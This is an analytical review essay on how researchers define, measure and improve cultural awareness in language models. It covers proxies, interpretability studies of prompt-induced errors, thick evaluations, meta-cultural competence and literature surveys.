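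Yamamoto and colleagues needed a control because a neuron that merely reacts to the names of countries might seem cultural. They wrote simple reading exercises whose answer was always a country named in the text, and discarded the neurons that mattered most for those exercises.

Other white-box studies face the same difficulty. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) reports an internal "feature", or recurring pattern of activity, that responds to olives and olive oil and is common to Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey. The paper treats this as a sign that the model has learned real cultural groupings. But Ma, Liang and colleagues (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, 2026) found that 45% to 90% of the features they had selected as signs of reasoning switched on when they inserted a few associated words into text without reasoning. They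 didn't study culture, but an olive feature could likewise be responding just to the word "olive".

The etiquette study by Arif and colleagues goes further by changing the model's internal processing and observing the effect on its answers. They built 9,261 scenarios from published country profiles and tested Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3.5-27B. In one scenario, a guest in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present. The documented custom is to put it aside and open it later. Some prompts also included a false claim, in this case that people there open gifts immediately.

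False claims in the prompt reduced the share of correct free-form answers from 58–75% to 16–43%. These errors could occur because a model lacked the correct information about a custom, or because the claim overrode it. To find out which, the team blocked Llama and Gemma from attending to the words of the claim while they answered. Correct answers rose from 18% to 58% in Llama and from 14% to 67% in Gemma, nearly identical to their scores when the prompt left out the claim. This suggests that in most cases the claim had overridden information the model already had.

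A black-box test could have shown much of this, since the models often answered correctly when the prompt contained no misleading claim. The internal evidence also shows where and how the claim affects the answer. Blocking it in only four of Llama's 32 layers produced 73% of the full effect, and blocking it in six of Gemma's 48 produced 86%. All three models also took in true statements about a custom at the same layers as false ones, which suggests that they do little to check a claim against what they learned in training.

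Arif and colleagues also found an American default in the models' internal states. In all three models, naming the United States changed the internal state less than naming any other country, as if it were already assumed. The models' answers showed the same default when the prompt named no country, which makes both results more credible.

The study supports the survey's expectation that white-box methods would be easier to interpret, but gives weaker support for their robustness. The internal states still depend on the prompts that produce them, and the details differ between models. In Llama, blocking eight attention heads (the small components that draw on earlier words) had nearly the same effect as blocking all 128 in the critical layers, but in Gemma eight heads accounted for much less. Outside researchers also can't run such tests on commercial models whose internals are private, so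 they still have to test those models with prompts and use placebo cues as a control.

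## What would better-grounded research on culture look like?

Adilazuarda and colleagues ask researchers to name the proxy that each dataset represents, build multilingual datasets from scratch, study systems in use, and work with other disciplines. They also ask for more work on neglected subjects and on white-box methods.

The survey's first request, that researchers name their proxy for culture, doesn't require a single definition of culture, which the survey describes as "virtually impossible". Two teams can disagree about what culture is and still compare results, as long as each says which part of it their data covers. Naming the proxy takes a sentence or two and no new data, but it doesn't show that the proxy was a good choice. A team could openly use country as its proxy just because country data was easy to get.

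The survey calls for new multilingual datasets because most of those it covers are in English, and many elements of a culture don't translate. Later work supports this call. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026), a review of more than 50 papers, describes Global-MMLU, a multilingual exam benchmark in which translated questions kept the assumptions of the English originals. Models also ranked differently when only the culturally sensitive questions counted. A Danish project found machine-translated data inadequate for testing cultural awareness and got better results with data from native speakers.

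A situated study examines a system as particular people use it in a particular setting. The survey found no situated study that worked out which proxies for culture matter for a given application. A recipe assistant may never need kinship terms, for example. Developers can also give a model facts it lacks by connecting it to a database or adding examples to the prompt. They therefore can't tell from a low benchmark score how badly the finished product will serve its users.

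Lastly, the survey recommends learning from anthropology and human-computer interaction. In *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) examined 20 benchmarks and identified six recurring problems, including treating countries as cultures, overlooking diversity within a culture, and relying on oversimplified survey formats. They recommend using real-world stories and involving the communities concerned in designing and checking the tests. They picked the benchmarks by hand, so their study doesn't show how common each problem is.

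### Is a theory missing?

Zhou and colleagues go further and propose filling the gap in theory with sociocultural linguistics. They see the variety of proxies as another sign of this gap, because nothing explains how food, etiquette and values fit together. Sociocultural linguistics studies how people create social identities through language and other signs. On this view, culture is something people do when they interact, so a fixed list of facts about a group can't capture it.

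A central concept in this theory is indexicality, the process by which a sign comes to point to a social meaning. In the United States, someone who calls a fizzy drink "pop" instead of "soda" may be showing that they come from the Midwest. Once people notice the pattern, "Midwesterners say 'pop'" becomes cultural knowledge, which can persist even after Midwesterners stop using the word.

Zhou and colleagues criticize datasets that researchers build by searching social media for statements of the form "in group X, people believe Y". Such statements record how the writers see the group, and the writers may be outsiders describing their culture shock. The statements also leave out what nobody thinks worth mentioning, and they can be out of date. People still describe "authentic" Pittsburghers in terms that originally referred to the city's immigrant, working-class past, although many residents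 now work in health care or higher education. Zhou and colleagues conclude that this kind of text mining can only produce stereotypes.

This criticism is milder than it sounds. They use "stereotype" in a technical sense, to mean a form that people explicitly talk about, and what people say about it can be true. They also accept that the datasets are useful. The argument applies only to text *about* a culture. The study of Hindi and Bengali honorifics, for example, counted the forms that Wikipedia's writers used, so it didn't depend on anyone's opinion of Hindi or Bengali speakers.

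Zhou and colleagues would like researchers to study exchanges in which people assert or dispute an identity. In one of their examples, a Latina high-school student asks a rival, in Spanish, what she is looking at. The rival tells the student not to speak Spanish to her because the student's Spanish isn't good enough. The two disagree about whether the student can claim to be authentically Mexican, but both treat Spanish as a sign of it. Zhou and colleagues concede that computational methods are far from modelling this.

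For now, they suggest aiming for localization, which means adapting one application to a specified group of users. Software companies were translating their menus long before machine translation worked well, because they only had to translate the text in the product. Developers then have to decide what the application is for and who will use it, which helps them see which proxies matter. A recipe application might need local substitutes for ingredients. For a health chatbot, differences in medical literacy may matter more than nationality, and adapting to a patient's presumed culture could stigmatize them.

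### Can close study cover many cultures?

Eric Orlowski, Hakim Norhashim and Tristan Koh also argue for a narrow focus in *'Too much alignment; not enough culture'*. They compare culture to a fractal, which reveals new detail at every scale, and argue that collecting more data will therefore never capture it completely. They borrow Geertz's idea of thick description and want models to produce "thick outputs", which convey cultural meaning as well as correct facts.

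They set three conditions for cultural alignment. The model must represent a clearly limited cultural context, it must be able to give nuanced responses, and each response must fit the context and intent of the user's prompt. Since the third condition depends on the user, they argue that only an individual interaction can be culturally aligned, not a model as a whole. They recommend ethnographic evaluation, such as observing how people use a system in real situations. But they report no experiment and give no full example of a thick output, so it's unclear whether two evaluators would agree on what counts as one.

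In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) tried something similar with AI-generated images. Thirty-seven people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India wrote prompts about their own cultures, commented on the resulting images, and discussed them in workshops lasting about four hours. They cared about accuracy, but also about what was missing, whether details belonged to their subculture, whether the elements fitted together, and what the image implied. A simple accuracy check could catch a badly drawn Lotus Tower, a Sri Lankan landmark, but would be less likely to catch people boating at a gurdwara (a Sikh place of worship), which one participant said is never done. Sometimes participants could only explain an objection by saying "there's a vibe".

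The participants also disagreed with one another, for instance about whether images of Pakistani women should show more Western clothes. Researchers can record both opinions in a workshop, but they have to choose between them when writing a benchmark with one correct answer.

This depth is hard to scale. Qadri and colleagues needed about 12 people per country, and at that rate the 75 countries in the etiquette study by Arif and colleagues would require more than 900. Even that many people would capture little of the variation within each country. Localization has a related problem, because a general-purpose chatbot has no single purpose or audience to adapt to. Qadri and colleagues want thick evaluations to supplement thin ones rather than replace them, which seems right. Thin evaluations can compare many groups, and thick ones can then show what those comparisons miss.

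### Testing whether a model can adapt

In *Meta-Cultural Competence*, Saha, Pandey and Choudhury (2025) respond to the problem of scale by changing what researchers test. They use the survey's taxonomy to define a culture as any intersection of demographic and semantic proxies. Their examples include Indonesian males and "canine lovers from Albuquerque". Even 20 yes-or-no attributes would produce over a million combinations, so nobody could test them all. They add that almost everyone belongs to at least one group that the data underrepresents.

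The definition is too broad. The survey used proxies for culture, but this definition treats them as culture itself, so dog lovers in Albuquerque count as a culture whether or not they share a way of life. The number of groups one can name also doesn't determine how many tests are needed. If these dog lovers greet people just as their neighbours do, they don't need their own test of greetings. But the argument requires only that models keep encountering unfamiliar cultures, which they will because cultures change and many lack good data.

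Saha and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment adapted from Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Pairs of friends stranded on two islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns how each pair talks, then cuts the cable and impersonates the people on one island. When a new pair arrives with a different shared history, the octopus has no pattern to imitate. It could refuse to answer, bluff, or stop to learn at fixed intervals, the last of which Saha and colleagues liken to retraining models on curated cultural data. They prefer a fourth strategy, in which the octopus notices that the pattern is unfamiliar, keeps the conversation going, and learns quickly.

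They call this ability meta-cultural competence, a term from research on communication between people. It has two parts. The first, variational awareness, is the model's ability to recognize that practices differ between cultures. The second, explication and negotiation, means explaining what one understands and asking about the rest, and is a property of the whole system, including how it interacts with users.

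### How to measure awareness of variation

Saha and colleagues explain variational awareness with the example of which side of the road people drive on. People drive on the right in about two-thirds of countries and on the left in the other third. A model asked which side people drive on should be unsure if the question names no country and certain if it names one.

They measure uncertainty as entropy, which is zero when one answer is certain and one bit when two answers are equally likely. With no country named, the correct entropy is

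−(2/3 × log₂ 2/3 + 1/3 × log₂ 1/3) ≈ 0.92 bits.

When a country is named, the entropy is zero. Their measure, Δ, is the model's entropy without a country minus its entropy with one, averaged over the countries. A model with the correct pattern would score 0.92 on this question. A model that always answered "right" with complete confidence would score zero, since naming a country would change nothing. A model that confidently gave the wrong side of the road for Kenya could still score high, because Δ is meant to measure awareness that customs vary, separately from knowledge of the customs.

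The team tried the measure on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, using 25 questions about everyday customs in five countries. They asked each question once without naming a country and once for each country. The table gives the average Δ, its standard deviation across the questions, the share of questions on which uncertainty fell as expected, and the share the model answered correctly.

| Country | Average Δ | Standard deviation | Uncertainty fell | Correct answers |
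|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | −0.023 | 0.494 | 40% | 44% |
| India | −0.049 | 0.528 | 48% | 44% |
| Iran | −0.293 | 0.605 | 24% | 44% |
| Kenya | −0.114 | 0.665 | 40% | 48% |
| USA | 0.094 | 0.427 | 48% | 36% |

Naming a country made the model less certain on average for every country except the United States. Even for the United States, uncertainty fell on only 12 of the 25 questions. But accuracy was lowest for the United States, which suggests that uncertainty and accuracy measure different things.

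The differences between countries are weak evidence, however. The standard deviations are much larger than the averages, and with 25 questions only Iran's average is more than two standard errors from zero. Saha and colleagues present the test as an illustration and acknowledge several limits. They estimated the model's uncertainty from the probability of the first word of each answer, and the model's general tendency to produce common words can distort that estimate. The method also requires access to those probabilities, which companies often don't provide for closed models.

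The experiment also had no placebo, such as a house number, to compare with the country's name. The new paper cites the study Choudhury co-wrote showing that irrelevant words can change a model's answers. But without a placebo, nobody can tell how much of the change in uncertainty came from the meaning of the country's name.

Driving is also an unusually easy case because each country has one rule. On many questions about values or festivals, people in the same country differ, and a good model should remain uncertain after learning where the user lives. A model that became certain anyway would score better on Δ. Lutz and colleagues found this fault in Llama-3.3-70B, which often put nearly all its probability on a single opinion.

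### Can models learn an unfamiliar culture?

The Llama experiment didn't test explication and negotiation, but later studies come closer. *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025) reports that training models to ask questions improved their results on cultural tests, even when the training data came from unrelated Reddit posts. But models both asked and answered the questions in these tests, so the study doesn't show that models can learn from a user.

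Liu, Reichart and Korhonen (2026), in *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions*, tested learning more directly. They had six small open models converse with a character from China, France, Japan, New Zealand or Saudi Arabia. Each small model had a social goal, which the character would grant only if the model followed a norm that nobody had explained to it. Gemma 4 31B, a larger model, played the character and then scored the small model's behaviour as 1 (followed the norm), 0 (partly followed it) or −1 (broke it).

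In the most effective method, the learner wrote down the norms it had inferred after each conversation and consulted its notes in later ones. This raised the average score of all six models. The best, Gemma4-E4B, went from 0.13 to 0.34. But in these tests the learner always had notes on the same scenario, so tests on new scenarios are better evidence that it had learned something general. Only Gemma4-E4B and Qwen3-8B were tested on new scenarios, and their gains were smaller, at 0.12 and 0.06.

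The team also invented norms, such as showing respect to children rather than seniors in all situations, so that the learner couldn't rely on what it already knew about a country. This is the closest equivalent to the octopus's new pair of friends. Over 15 scenarios, notes raised Gemma4-E4B's score from −0.42 to −0.03, so it still broke the norms about as often as it followed them. The model also received a score after every conversation, which real users seldom give. Larger models may well do better, but the study didn't test any of the leading ones as learners.

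Applying a norm seems to be harder than noticing it. In two of the three model families, larger and smaller models inferred the norms about equally well, but the larger ones generally behaved better. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) found a similar gap in state-of-the-art models, which reliably inferred a user's background but adapted their answers to it only when researchers guided them to reason about it.

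A single score for "cultural competence" would hide that gap. *Defining Cultural Capabilities for AI Evaluation* (Nejadgholi, Kianpour et al., 2026) treats meta-cultural competence as a long-term aim that leaves open what to measure now. The paper proposes three levels, illustrated by a Japanese user who wants help apologizing to an older colleague. Awareness is knowing the relevant customs, sensitivity is presenting them without implying that all Japanese workplaces are alike, and competence is adjusting the advice as the conversation continues. Researchers could test each level separately, without first building a model that can handle any culture.

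### A test closer to real use

In *Reading between the Lines* (2025), Saha, Pandey and Choudhury, with Harshit Gupta, also studied the practical task of helping people understand book reviews written in another culture. They showed 50 people in India, Mexico and the United States English-language reviews, from the website Goodreads, of books from Ethiopia, India and the United States. Readers marked whatever they found unfamiliar or hard to understand, and GPT-4o sorted these passages into cultural and non-cultural ones. Indian readers often marked references to Al Gore, for instance, while American and Mexican readers marked "topper", an Indian term for a top student.

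The paper reports that 83% of the reviews contained at least one cultural item that someone found difficult. The team used GPT-3.5 to select reviews likely to contain such items, so this figure isn't an estimate for Goodreads as a whole. (The paper gives the number of reviews as 57 in some places and 60 in another.) Readers had a cultural difficulty in 200 of the 611 individual readings (33%).

The team then gave GPT-4o a reader's country and taste in books and asked it to find the items that person might not understand. It found about 65% of the cultural items that readers had marked, and readers had marked about 49% of the items it flagged. Results were similar for the three countries. As Saha told MBZUAI for *What LLMs get wrong about culture — and how to fix them* (2025), "they do equally bad across cultures". The 49% may understate GPT-4o's precision, since a flagged item could confuse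 people who weren't among the 50 readers. GPT-4o had also decided which difficulties were cultural, so it helped create the answers the team judged it against.

The study partly follows the survey's recommendation to do situated research. It used real reviews and real readers, and it started from what people struggled with instead of a researcher's list of cultural facts. But the readers never used GPT-4o's explanations, so the study doesn't show whether the model would have helped them.

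### Has the field followed the survey?

In *CULTUREMINE*, Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest evidence so far. They reviewed more than 375 papers published up to 2025, over half of them from that year. Of these papers, 320 contributed a dataset. On cultural knowledge, for example, they found more than 100 dataset contributions but fewer than 20 that improved a system. They recommend that researchers now concentrate on improving systems.

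The survey itself called for new datasets, so how researchers made them is better evidence of whether the field heeded it than how abundant they are. Chakraborty and colleagues found that teams used social-science theories and established value surveys less often than other sources, and relied more on coarse proxies. They suggest that researchers may be sacrificing conceptual rigour for scale and convenience. They also found that 82% of the papers on improving systems, and 94% of those on new evaluation methods, dealt with only one cultural ability, although a deployed system may need several at once.

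The review probably makes the field look somewhat less interdisciplinary than it is, because it drew mainly on the ACL Anthology and excluded papers whose main contribution was to sociolinguistics or sociology. Those papers are the most likely to use theories from these fields. The review also doesn't count how many papers name their proxy or study a system in use, so it can't show whether researchers have acted on those two requests. Its online catalogue does label every paper with the proxy it used, which gives readers some of the missing information when a paper doesn't name its proxy.
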